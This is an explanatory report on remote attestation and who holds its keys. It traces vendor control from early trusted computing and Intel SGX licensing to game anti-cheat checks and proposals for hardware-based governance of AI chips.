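# Who holds the attestation keys: vendor control in consumer devices and in the governance of AI chips

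## How remote attestation works and what its key holders can do

In remote attestation, a device sends a distant party a signed statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, and that party checks the statement before dealing with the device. The *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many security chip standards, defines the aim as determining that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software "without unauthorized modifications". Companies use attestation on phones, laptops, network equipment and cloud servers.

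The statement is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it, and in most products the device's maker issued that key. The same company often keeps the list of acceptable software and runs the service that checks devices, which gives it a say in what people can use for banking or work. A familiar example is Google's Play Integrity, which Android apps use to check the phone they run on. Nvidia runs a verification service for its data-centre GPUs, the processors that much of AI depends on. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Nvidia also announced in November 2026 that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs must use another of its tools, Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that this tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department.

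### Signatures, certificates and protected hardware

A digital signature needs two matching keys, a private key that its holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder feeds a message and the private key into a signing function and gets a signature. Anyone else can feed the message, the signature and the public key into a checking function, which returns "valid" only if the private key produced the signature and nobody has altered the message since. To show whose key it is, another party issues a certificate, a statement that a given public key belongs to, say, chip number 4711, signed with that party's own private key. Checking that signature takes the other party's public key, which may come with a certificate from someone higher up, and so on until the chain reaches a root certificate that the checker already holds and accepts without further proof. This root certificate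 and the hardware that protects the device's key form the root of trust, on which all the other checks depend. Whoever holds the private key at the top can add new chips to the chain at will.

The device's key needs protection because a recipient cannot simply trust a computer's report about itself. In *What does Remote Attestation buy you?*, the security engineer Matthew Garrett explains that such a report is believable only if the machine that sent it has trustworthy code, and the recipient cannot tell whether it does. The remedy is a component that the main software cannot alter. On most PCs this is a Trusted Platform Module, a small, low-power chip that does little besides cryptography.

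Many phones and servers use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its owner or operator. Manufacturers now build TEEs into ordinary processors and increasingly into AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A common design encrypts data as it moves from the processor to memory, so that the operator's management software can read only ciphertext. Attestation lets a remote user confirm which program is running inside the TEE. Users must still trust the hardware, which *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) treats as a fundamental challenge for the technology. Researchers have given them some reason to doubt it by repeatedly extracting secrets from TEEs, for instance by manipulating a processor's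 voltage until it made revealing errors.

### One attestation, step by step

The standard vocabulary for remote attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes a device that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that checks the evidence and returns a result, and a relying party that acts on the result. An endorser vouches for the hardware, and another party provides the reference values, a list of approved software fingerprints. The document describes both the endorser and the reference value provider as "typically a manufacturer".

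1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip. It can generate the key in the factory and copy it over, or have the chip generate it internally so that the secret never leaves. It then signs a certificate for the matching public key. In many designs the permanent key only certifies another one, the attestation key, which signs the reports. The device's owner usually cannot read or change any of these keys, since an owner who could do so would be able to forge reports.

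2. The chip measures the software as the device starts. Read-only code runs first and computes a hash of the next program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes. That program then measures the one after it before handing over control, up to the core of the operating system. In a typical design a protected register accumulates the results by the rule: new value = H(old value, H(next program)), where H is the hash function. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a malicious program that starts late cannot erase the trace of what ran before it.

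3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. Without it, a compromised device could replay a good report from last week.

4. The device signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce with its attestation key.

5. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificate chain up to a root it already accepts.

6. It compares the measurements with the reference values.

7. It looks up whether anyone has revoked a certificate in the chain, that is, declared it no longer valid. A manufacturer would do this after a key had leaked, for example.

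8. It issues a verdict, which can be a bare pass or fail or a longer list of findings. The relying party applies its own rules to the verdict and grants or denies access.

The report can reach the verifier in two ways. The device can send it to the verifier and carry the signed verdict to the relying party, like a traveller with a passport, or the relying party can collect the report and forward it to the verifier, like an employer running a background check. In both cases, Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party treat a device as non-compliant by default, so an offline verifier has the same effect as one that returns a fail.

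No measurement covers the root of trust, and it cannot produce meaningful evidence about itself, as the Trusted Computing Group acknowledges in its framework. The verifier therefore has to rely on an endorser's statement, which in practice is the manufacturer's assurance that it built the chip correctly and protected the keys.

### A phone and a bank

Suppose a phone runs the operating system it shipped with, and its owner opens a banking app. The bank's server releases account data only to phones that pass attestation, so it forwards the phone's report to a verifier that the manufacturer runs. The phone passes. The owner then installs a different operating system, whose developer fixes security holes faster than the manufacturer does, and opens the app again.

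| Check | Factory system | Replacement system |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce matches | Yes | Yes |
| Signature is valid | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate chain reaches the manufacturer's root | Yes | Yes |
| Measurements appear among the reference values | Yes | No |
| Certificates are free of revocation | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

Both reports are genuine and accurate, and the phone is no easier to break into than before. The only check whose result changed is whether the operating system's fingerprint is on a list. No step measures how secure the operating system is, so a factory system with a well-known security hole keeps passing as long as its fingerprint stays on the list.

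The bank still has a reason to reject unlisted fingerprints. One could belong to a system that a thief altered to steal passwords, and the verifier cannot distinguish that system from a safe replacement by its hash alone. Somebody has to examine the software and add its fingerprint to the list. Here only the manufacturer can do that, and it may well compete with the developer of the replacement system.

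### Five powers

Nearly every step above depends on a decision that some person or company makes. A vendor that makes all of them has five powers:

- It issues device keys. Only a chip with a certificate under the vendor's root can produce a report that the verifier will accept.
- It approves software, by deciding which fingerprints go into the reference values.
- It revokes keys, and every attestation that rests on a revoked key fails. Revoking a certificate high in the chain cuts off all the devices beneath it at once.
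- It runs the verifier and so returns the verdict. It can also see which devices come up for checking, and when.
- It sets the terms of access to the verifier, such as who may use it, at what price and under what contract.

The architecture does not require one company to hold all five roles. Birkholz and colleagues allow any combination, and they describe owners who run their own endorsers to vouch only for the devices they possess. A verifier can also limit its trust to particular devices by storing their keys directly. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that the manufacturer usually supplies the reference values but may not be the most trusted source, and it leaves the choice to the verifier's policy. Convenience still favours relying on one company. A bank that accepts signed verdicts from a single verifier has one company to trust and one format to handle, whereas appraising the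 raw evidence itself would mean keeping up with every device maker's certificates and software releases.

### Vouching for the false and refusing the true

A key holder can misuse these powers by vouching for something false or by refusing to vouch for something true.

Anyone who has a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports for any software without possessing the chip, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone who can certify keys could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, sign a certificate for it, write a report with the measurements the verifier expects, add the nonce and sign the report. It would pass every check in the table. A thief who steals the key or a government that compels the vendor gains the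 same ability, so this can happen even if the vendor is honest. The forgery harms whoever relied on the report, such as a customer who sent private data to a server believing it ran audited code.

A vendor that refuses attestation can harm the device's owner or the maker of a rival product. It can decline to certify a device, leave a fingerprint off the approved list, revoke a valid key, return a failing result or withhold access to the verifier. None of these requires a false signature that an outsider could expose. Refusing chosen users, products or countries while continuing to serve others is called selective denial. Lock-in occurs when people stay with a vendor because they would otherwise lose the services that require its attestation.

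Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) recommends that vendors publish their software in an open repository, backed by a log that nobody can rewrite undetected, so that an operator cannot secretly deploy a malicious build. That helps against false vouching, but not against the other danger, that a vendor declines to list a developer's honest system.

Refusal does no harm until a relying party requires attestation. The phone with the replacement system still makes calls and works with every bank that does not require a verdict. The Trusted Computing Group's article likewise notes that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs results that nobody reads, so privileges must depend on the outcome. Once they do, mistakes also become expensive. The article warns that one bad attestation signal can wrongly condemn data-centre hardware worth millions.

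Standards and industry bodies disagree about how freely services should demand attestation. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which looks after the long-term design of the internet, warned in September 2023 that requiring attestation for otherwise open services would lock users into a limited range of applications and hamper security research. The IAB (2023) called attestation valuable for services that restrict access on purpose, and asked open services that use it to keep a fallback for devices that cannot attest. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group that promotes TEEs, objected that the harm comes from a particular policy decision, and that the attestation mechanism is also used to detect unpatched software and protect workloads from malware. The Consortium's argument holds for an employer that checks its own laptops against its own list, because the same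 organisation owns the devices, writes the list and decides on access. Mechanism and policy are harder to separate where a vendor supplies both. For example, when a bank turns on a vendor's check, the vendor has already decided which operating systems can pass it.

### Why AI governance wants attestation

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature of an AI chip or its firmware that reports on or restricts the chip's use, for security or governance. HEMs attract interest because AI computation is hard to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computations, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical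 check. Attestation could provide one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that sign certificates about which code and data produced a model, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security hardware that could verify a chip's approximate location or the total computation behind a training run. Ansari judges that attestation of AI workloads still requires research and development to meet the standard that governance needs. Even perfect attestation could establish that a particular model used a particular amount of computation, but not whether the output was harmful, as *Resourced Authority* (2026) stresses.

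The relying party in these proposals is often a regulator or a treaty body, which can make attestation a legal condition of using the chip. An operator whose chips fail could not switch to a more lenient relying party, as a bank customer might switch banks. Some proposals would have the chip run only under a signed, expiring licence, and *Resourced Authority* locates governing authority in the key that signs it. The vendor's share of that authority would depend on which keys and services it keeps. Each of the eight cases that follow, four from consumer devices and four from AI chips, therefore states which of the five powers the vendor held or would hold, who was refused, and what recourse they had.

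## The early warnings about trusted computing on PCs

Many of the worries about attestation date from a plan to redesign the PC. In October 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), as Markoff reported in *Fears of Misuse of Encryption System Are Voiced* (2002). The alliance published a specification for a security chip in 2000, but few people noticed until June 2002, when Microsoft announced Palladium, a version of Windows planned for 2004 that would let outsiders check what software a PC was running. As criticism grew, Microsoft renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base, and the alliance relaunched itself as the Trusted Computing Group.

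Palladium needed four new hardware features, which Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, described in *Trusted Computing* (2003). The first kept programs out of each other's memory, and the second protected the path from keyboard to program to screen against spyware. The third, sealed storage, encrypted data with a key derived from the machine and the program, so that only the same program on the same machine could open it. The fourth was remote attestation.

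This effort produced a chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Microsoft never shipped Palladium in the form it had announced, but PC makers kept installing TPMs, and ISO/IEC made the chip's specification an international standard, *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009).

### Anderson on the price of leaving

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, asked what the companies stood to gain. In *Cryptography and Competition Policy* (2003), he began with printer manufacturers, some of which had put authentication chips in their ink cartridges so that a printer could refuse a refilled cartridge or print badly with it. Each company had to design its own barrier, and outsiders soon got around most of the early ones. Trusted computing would give every software vendor a strong, ready-made barrier.

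Anderson's economic argument starts with the claim that the present value of a company's locked-in customers equals what it would cost them all to move to a competitor. If they were worth more, a competitor could profitably pay them to switch, and if they were worth less, the company could raise its prices.

Suppose a firm would have to spend $100,000 on retraining, installation and file conversion to replace Microsoft Office with a free program. Microsoft can charge the firm licence fees worth up to about $100,000 in present value before switching saves it money. If the files become harder to convert and the cost of switching rises to $200,000, Microsoft can charge twice as much for the same product. Anderson concluded that if switching became twice as hard, Microsoft's software business should logically double in value.

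He expected file conversion to become much harder because companies would hold documents that other people controlled. A law firm, for instance, might receive client papers that only certain named partners could open, and might need to keep them for six years in case of a malpractice claim. The firm would need each client's permission to move the papers to a Linux system. Some clients would have fallen out with the firm by then and would refuse, so the firm would have to keep a Windows system running alongside the new one.

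The argument is weaker for customers who have not yet chosen a product, because vendors competing to win them may give up the future profits. Anderson quotes the economist Hal Varian making this point about printers, where expensive cartridges can pay for cheap machines. Varian thought the markets for operating systems and for music and video were too concentrated for competition to have the same effect.

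Anderson also asked who would approve software if the PC's owner no longer had the last word. He read the original specification as implying a central hierarchy under an industry consortium. Microsoft later said sellers of applications and content would each decide which systems to accept. Anderson suspected that this arrangement would be harder on a rival operating system, because a Linux supplier would have to persuade many companies in several countries and would have no central authority to sue. If Disney refused to sell films to Linux users, Microsoft could tell the antitrust authorities that this was Disney's decision.

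### Schoen's owner override

Schoen thought three of the four features were useful but attestation, as designed, was dangerous. Websites had no reliable way to tell which software a visitor used, so visitors could ignore unreasonable demands. When some banks insisted on Microsoft's browser, for example, customers set other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. The same trick worked when Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned rival browsers away. Attestation would let a site demand proof of which software a visitor was using.

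A year later, in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (2004), Schoen argued that this could shut out smaller systems even if nobody intended it. Examining a new system well enough to approve it might cost millions of dollars, he wrote, so developers would start with the most popular systems. The others would then get worse support and lose more users.

Before attestation, supporters of a minority system could make it compatible with other systems themselves. The developers of Samba, a free file server, studied how Windows machines exchanged files and wrote a compatible program without Microsoft's help. With attestation, a compatible program is useless until the other side agrees to add it to its list of approved software, and the other side has the least reason to spend money on that.

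Schoen proposed a remedy in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, an article for Linux Journal. An owner who was physically at the computer could have the TPM sign a report with measurements of the owner's choice. If the phone with the replacement operating system had this feature, its owner could make it report the factory system's fingerprint, and the bank would let the phone in. A virus could not use the override, because using it requires a person at the machine. An employer that owned its staff's computers would keep the override for itself and could still detect unauthorised changes.

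According to Schoen, the members of the Trusted Computing Group resisted the idea. He accepted that the idea would prevent game companies from using attestation to stop cheating. It would also prevent research projects that borrow volunteers' computers from using attestation to check that the volunteers returned honest results.

### Replies to the critics

Some early criticism was wrong. IBM's David Safford published a rebuttal in October 2002 that corrected several misconceptions, according to *Safford II* (2002), a blog post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Schoen himself told readers that the new PCs would still run any software they liked.

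Developers of trusted computing also answered that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could decline to send a report or turn the TPM off. Schoen replied that people would face heavy pressure to attest once important services required it. An anonymous supporter of the technology objected in *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) that some services would never exist unless their providers could protect them, so a user who refused to attest might be giving up something that would not otherwise have been offered.

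The same writer likened the override to fixing the limitations of certificates by letting anyone forge them. The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold similarly concluded in *Owner Override* (2003) that the override would defeat every service that has to guard against its own users. A game company, for example, wants to know whether a player has altered the game on their own PC. If owners can choose the measurements, a cheater's report looks the same as an honest player's, and the company learns nothing from either. A regulator checking a data centre's chips would face the same problem, because the operator under inspection owns them.

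Bechtold suggested a legal rule instead. Devices would always report truthfully, but services could reject a system only for security reasons and would have to accept any comparably secure system. He recognized the rule's weakness, which is that a company can easily present a commercial motive as a security concern.

In its 2005 principles, the Trusted Computing Group asked for attestation to be opt-in, called coercion "not an appropriate use" of the technology and pointed out that it had deliberately avoided creating a single root. But Stanford CIS (2005) noted that the principles were not binding and that the group considered preventing anticompetitive behaviour outside its scope. Stanford CIS also doubted that leaving the choice of roots to the market would keep one root from becoming dominant.

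### What Direct Anonymous Attestation hides

The designers did change the technology to address a different complaint, about privacy. Every TPM has a unique permanent key, and if it used that key to identify itself, services could compare records and track one machine across the internet. The first solution was an intermediary, the Privacy CA, which checked the permanent key and certified a new attestation key. But this intermediary had to take part in every transaction, and it could reveal which machine each new key belonged to.

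Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published a better scheme in 2004, Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), and the Trusted Computing Group adopted it for version 1.2 of the TPM. It works roughly as follows, according to Camenisch's *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (2007). The TPM holds a secret number f, and an issuer certifies it without learning what it is. When the TPM attests, it gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a certified secret. Such a proof convinces the verifier that the statement is true and reveals nothing else, so the verifier sees neither f nor the certificate. The TPM also sends

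N = ζ^f,

where ζ is a public number from a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out f from N.

If the TPM picks a random ζ for each visit, N also changes each time, and the service cannot link the visits. If ζ is computed from the service's name, N is the same on every visit to that service but different elsewhere, like a separate pseudonym for each website. Chen, in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, describes linkability as the user's choice. Camenisch lets the verifier decide whether to accept a random ζ, so a service can require visits to be linkable.

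N also helps to detect stolen keys. If a thief extracts f from a chip and publishes it, a verifier can compute ζ^f and reject any report with a matching N. It can also flag an N that appears far too often, which suggests that many machines are sharing one key.

DAA therefore makes it hard for a service to refuse a particular person's machine on a first visit. The service still sees the software measurements, which are why it requests attestation, so it can reject an anonymous user for running Linux. The issuer also still decides which chips get a certificate.

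### Twenty years later, games

For most of the next two decades, hardly any consumer service asked for a TPM's attestation. The anonymous supporter had predicted in 2003 that attestation would be among the last parts of trusted computing to arrive, because it needed a worldwide system of certificates and revocation. Anderson's fear about documents did not come true on a large scale, and rival office programs still open most Office files. Websites generally do not demand attestation from PCs either, although Google proposed a browser version, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. Film companies did get strong copy protection, but it depends on the graphics processor, as Garrett's *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM* (2025) states.

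Microsoft then required TPM 2.0 for Windows 11, released in 2021, and game companies could start to count on players having one. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) made TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot compulsory for playing Black Ops 7 on a PC. Secure Boot makes a computer start only software signed with keys that its firmware accepts. The publisher, Activision, planned to verify these settings remotely through Microsoft's Azure servers from the game's launch in November 2025, since a cheater could fake a check that ran only on the player's own PC. Battlefield 6, by contrast, needs Secure Boot but not a TPM, according to Overclock3D's *Call of Duty*. Riot, which makes Valorant, lets players load its anti-cheat software only on demand if their Windows 11 PC passes six security checks, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026).

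Owners of older PCs and Linux users both lose out. TechRadar's *Call of Duty* warned that owners of older PCs would apparently be unable to play Black Ops 7, and the technology site TechSpot judged that the new rules effectively tie Call of Duty and Battlefield to Windows. Call of Duty, Battlefield and Valorant do not run on the Steam Machine, the Linux-based PC that Valve began selling in June 2026, according to Homola's *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil* (2026). Attestation is only part of the reason, because these games also rely on anti-cheat software that runs deep inside Windows. Still, Homola describes a wall that game studios built around Windows, to Microsoft's benefit, which is close to what Anderson expected from Disney.

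In October 2026 Epic Games announced that some Linux users would be able to play Fortnite. The game had never been available on Linux, which Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) attributes to weaker anti-cheat protection there. Epic's new anti-cheat system, EAC Linux v2, requires a TPM, Secure Boot with attestation, and a kernel (the core of the operating system) signed with a key on a list that Epic maintains. Epic says it wants to make the list open source and invites the makers of Linux distributions (versions of Linux) to apply. This partly vindicates the anonymous supporter, since attestation is about to make the game available to some Linux users.

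It also fits Schoen's warning about minority systems, which used an online game as its example. OpenNET's *Тестирование Epic Games Launcher для Linux* (2026) lists nine distributions whose verified boot is already good enough, including Ubuntu, Fedora and Debian. Schroth reports in *Fortnite is coming to Linux via Easy Anti-Cheat Linux v2* (2026) that Valve's handheld Steam Deck is not supported yet, though Epic says it is in contact with Valve. People who build their own kernel can sign it with their own key and satisfy Secure Boot, but they will fail Epic's check. Epic's reason is that a custom kernel could feed false data to the anti-cheat software, which an owner override would also make possible.

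The five powers that the phone maker held in the earlier example are split among several companies here. TPM manufacturers issue the device keys. For Black Ops 7, Microsoft's servers take part in the verification, and Activision requires players to pass it. On Linux, Epic approves the signing keys and sets the terms. Activision offers refused players guides for changing their settings and sends those with firmware problems to their motherboard's manufacturer. A refused Linux user needs the distribution's maintainers to apply to Epic. Some Linux users could lose access to games they already have, because developers whose games run under Epic's older system can switch to the new one, which would lock out players on unlisted distributions.

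## Intel SGX and the enclaves that needed Intel's approval

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a TEE inside the processor that protects selected parts of a program. Its attestations cover much less of a computer's software than a TPM's do, and they leave out the operating system. According to Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs*, SGX arrived in 2015 with the sixth generation of Core processors. Developers needed Intel's permission to use it in a finished product, and only Intel could check the attestations. Intel later gave some of this control to companies that run servers. It also dropped SGX from new consumer processors, which stopped some films from playing on new PCs.

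### What an enclave protects

The protected part of a program is called an enclave. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) gives the example of a cloud service that processes medical images without the cloud company seeing them. Users upload encrypted images and send the decryption keys to an enclave on the company's server. The enclave contains the code that decrypts the images, processes them and encrypts the results. The code that receives and stores the encrypted files can stay outside the enclave because it handles only encrypted data.

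The processor reserves a region of memory for enclaves and blocks all other software, even the operating system, from accessing it, so the cloud company should not be able to read the images. Costan and Devadas doubted that SGX was secure enough for this purpose, and researchers later found many vulnerabilities in it.

To start an enclave, the operating system copies its code into protected memory while the processor computes a hash of the code. A processor instruction called EINIT then compares this hash with the one in a certificate signed by the enclave's author. If the hashes match, EINIT records a hash of the author's public key, so later checks can identify both the code and its author.

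### A token from Intel

On the original SGX processors, EINIT required both a matching hash and a token from the launch enclave, which Intel had written. The launch enclave issued a token only if the enclave author's key was on Intel's list of approved signers. It protected the token with a secret key that the processor would derive only for a launch enclave signed by Intel, so nobody else could produce a valid token. The launch enclave needed no token because the processor held a fixed fingerprint of Intel's public key and exempted enclaves signed with that key. A PC's owner could not change the fingerprint to approve enclaves without Intel.

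Developers could build debug enclaves without being on the list, but SGX does not protect those from inspection or tampering. To ship a protected enclave, they had to get on the list, which required signing a commercial licence agreement. The licence was "free but subject to approval", according to Intel's *Unable to Determine Fees for a Production License*.

Intel expected applicants to describe their application in detail and to show that they developed software securely. They also had to keep their signing key in tamper-proof hardware, with physical security such as cameras, guards or background checks. Aumasson (2016), in *SGX Secure Enclaves In Practice*, told developers to expect contact with Intel staff and a non-disclosure agreement. A large software company could meet these conditions far more easily than a volunteer offering a free password manager.

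A rejected applicant could send Intel more information and have the application re-examined, according to a licensing FAQ from Intel (2016). The FAQ mentions no outside appeal. Under its *Software and Services License Agreement*, Intel could also remove an approved developer's key from the list immediately if it reasonably believed this was "reasonably prudent or necessary". The developer could object in writing. Senior managers from both companies would then negotiate for five business days, and executives for another ten, before the developer could seek another remedy. Either side could end the agreement without a reason at each anniversary, on 30 days' notice. The agreement capped Intel's total liability at $100.

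A removal could take effect quickly. Intel explained in a 2018 white paper that SGX software tried to download the current list each time a PC restarted. An enclave whose signer was not on the list would fail to load. It is unclear how often Intel refused or removed anyone.

### Whom launch control served

Costan and Devadas called launch control perhaps the most troubling finding of their security analysis. Intel's public documentation hardly explained its purpose, but they found that Intel's patents describe the launch enclave as a way to check that each enclave's author has a business relationship with Intel. They cautioned that the patents might reflect an early design, but the licensing process Intel adopted worked much as the patents described.

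In "Intel SGX Explained", Victor Costan and Srinivas Devadas worried about competition because Intel had a near-monopoly on desktop and server processors. If SGX became essential to cloud computing, Intel could choose "winners and losers" among the companies that depended on SGX. It could, for example, delay a licence for a start-up whose product competed with its own.

Intel justified the approval process mainly on security grounds. It argued that launching an enclave put a developer in a position of trust on someone else's machine, and it wanted to keep out malware and spyware. Costan and Devadas replied that the operating system could screen enclaves instead. It loads every enclave, so it has access to the initial code and the author's certificate, which is at least as much information as the launch enclave has. The owner could therefore set any rule that Intel could and have the operating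 system enforce it. They concluded that a separate launch enclave made sense only for enforcing rules that were bad for the owner.

Malware is the most serious objection to their view. An attacker could start a harmless-looking enclave, use attestation to obtain encrypted malicious code from a server, and decrypt it inside the enclave, where antivirus software cannot read it. Costan and Devadas accepted that this would defeat antivirus programs that search memory for known patterns. But an enclave must ask the operating system to use the disk or the network, so an antivirus program could still monitor those requests.

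Intel's approval procedure also limited how well its list could protect against malware. According to the white paper, developers applied with an empty or dummy enclave, which was enough to identify their signing key. Once Intel approved the key, the developer could sign other enclaves with it. Intel could use the list to cut off a developer who misbehaved, but being on the list didn't prove that a particular enclave was safe.

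In 2018 Intel mentioned privacy as another purpose of the launch enclave, which could keep other enclaves from misusing a chip's permanent identifier. Costan and Devadas had already considered a similar argument. They wrote that the operating system could also restrict access to such identifiers, and that a malicious operating system could track the machine anyway by its network adapter's address.

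### Signatures that only Intel could check

Intel also controlled attestation, which used a signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a form of the Direct Anonymous Attestation developed for TPMs. Each chip has its own private key, but all the chips in a group share one public key. Intel grouped chips by type and security version, and a group could contain millions of machines.

During manufacturing, Intel burned a different secret into each chip and kept a copy in a database. The chip obtained its private attestation key later, on the customer's computer. An Intel enclave there used a key derived from the secret to prove to Intel's provisioning service that the chip was genuine, and the chip then joined a group and obtained its attestation key. A second secret, which the chip generated itself and Intel never learned, protected data that enclaves stored on the computer.

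To attest, an enclave obtained a report about itself from the processor and passed it to a quoting enclave written by Intel. The quoting enclave checked the report, signed it with the chip's EPID key, and encrypted the result with Intel's public key (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019, *OPERA*). The developer who had asked for the attestation could not read the result and had to forward it to the Intel Attestation Service, which decrypted it and returned a signed verdict.

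This arrangement let Intel see which developer was checking which enclave and when, who had signed the enclave, and possibly the developer's IP address. Intel could not see which chip had produced the attestation signature, so EPID protected the computer owner's privacy better than the developer's. Developers also depended on Intel's servers being online. Intel aimed for 99.9% availability but did not guarantee it.

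The mathematics of EPID did not require Intel to check every signature. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with OPERA, which uses EPID but has its own enclaves issue the keys and sign the attestations. Developers can check the signatures themselves, and Intel does not learn about individual attestations. OPERA's enclaves must still regularly pass a check by Intel's service, for example once a day, because only Intel can confirm that the underlying chip is genuine and up to date.

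Intel allowed companies to build their own attestation systems if they could place a key in an enclave securely. That could work for a company setting up its own servers, but it would be hard on millions of customers' PCs. A security update could also force the company to reinstall the keys.

### What server customers won

In December 2018 Intel loosened both controls. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) attributes the change to consistent requests from large enterprises and service providers to run their own attestation. Some did not want to outsource decisions about trust, and others ran servers that could not reach the internet.

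The first change, Flexible Launch Control, lets the machine's owner decide which enclaves may start. Processors with this feature store the fingerprint of an approved signing key in registers that system software can change. On Linux, this effectively removed the approval step. Scott, a moderator on Intel's forum, explained that the software writes the fingerprint of whichever key signed the enclave into the registers just before launch, so any signed enclave can start.

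The second change was a set of tools called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which replaced EPID with ordinary digital signatures. Intel certifies a key for each chip, and that key is used to certify the quoting enclave's attestation key. A data centre can download the certificates in advance and check attestations on its own servers. DCAP lacks EPID's group anonymity, but a company checking machines it owns has little use for that. Developers need no commercial licence if third parties control both launch and attestation, according to Intel's *Register Your Production Enclave*.

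| Power | Original SGX | Servers with Flexible Launch Control and DCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing device keys | Intel | Intel |
| Approving software | Intel, through its list of signers | The owner decides which enclaves start; Intel rules on which versions of SGX's own components are secure |
| Revoking keys | Intel | Intel |
| Running the verifier | Intel | Anyone |
| Setting the terms of access | Intel, through a commercial licence | Intel, through terms of use for its certificates |

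### What Intel kept

Every DCAP attestation still depends on Intel's root certificate. According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation of a product for analysing confidential data, only Intel knows the private keys of the root and of the certificate below it, which certifies individual chips. Intel also knows each chip's root provisioning key, the secret from which the chip derives its certified key, so users must trust Intel to guard its copy. The owner has no second root to use instead, though some later proposals for AI chips would provide one.

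Intel also decides which versions of SGX count as secure. Intel's *Orientation Guide* lists the data a verifier needs besides the chip's certificate: revocation lists, security version information and the identity of the approved quoting enclave. Intel signs and publishes all of it. When researchers find a flaw, Intel decides how affected machines appear in an attestation.

Intel once planned to enforce a set of 2022 updates through its EPID attestation service. Machines without the updates could then fail attestation even though nothing on them had changed. Intel postponed enforcement because of partner feedback and problems with the updates on some products, aiming for no later than 18 April 2023, as Sahira_Intel announced in *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*. Companies that instead run their own DCAP verifier can give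 outdated machines a grace period, for which Intel provides guidance, but they still rely on Intel to tell them which machines are outdated.

Customers need no commercial licence for the certificates, but Intel requires them to accept its terms of use and store the certificates locally. They also have to keep up with changes to the service. Intel planned to shut down two older versions of its interface in October 2025 and later gave customers until 30 April 2026, according to Scott_R_Intel's *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*.

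### Blu-ray and the retirement of SGX on PCs

While Intel was giving server customers more control, it was abandoning SGX on consumer PCs. Intel confirmed in a support notice that it had deprecated SGX from the 11th generation of Core processors onward. This affected people who had probably never heard of SGX, because the copy protection on Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, which hold films in 4K, required it on a PC. Someone who moved a disc drive and licensed player software from a 10th-generation PC with SGX to an 11th-generation one could no longer watch the same discs in 4K.

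CyberLink, which makes the player PowerDVD, said that supporting Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on newer processors was no longer feasible, according to gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022). CyberLink also warned that driver updates might remove SGX from older machines. Ordinary 1080p Blu-ray discs still worked, but in a notice last reviewed in September 2024, Intel offered no way to play the 4K discs on the new chips.

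Intel stopped including a processor feature that the film industry's rules required for playback, so the discs would not play on PCs with its newer processors. Intel did not have to revoke a key or reject anyone's software. Disc owners had no contract with Intel and no procedure for objecting. They could keep an older PC or find another way to watch the films.

Intel ended the EPID service on 2 April 2025 because, it said, many of the products that used it were past the end of their support and newer ones worked only with DCAP. Customers had advance notice, and Intel had restricted the service's development environment in September 2024, according to Intel's *End of Life Announcement*. But no other company could take over the checking of EPID attestations, because the quoting enclave had encrypted them for Intel. A DCAP verifier would be less exposed to a similar shutdown because it could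 continue for a while with stored certificates, although its information about revoked keys and security flaws would become outdated.

Intel recommended that customers switch to DCAP or to Trust Authority, a newer service in which Intel again runs the verifier. Owners of the oldest SGX chips could not simply switch to DCAP. Intel said that all consumer processors with SGX supported EPID, but the Core chips it lists for DCAP start with the eighth generation and need Flexible Launch Control.

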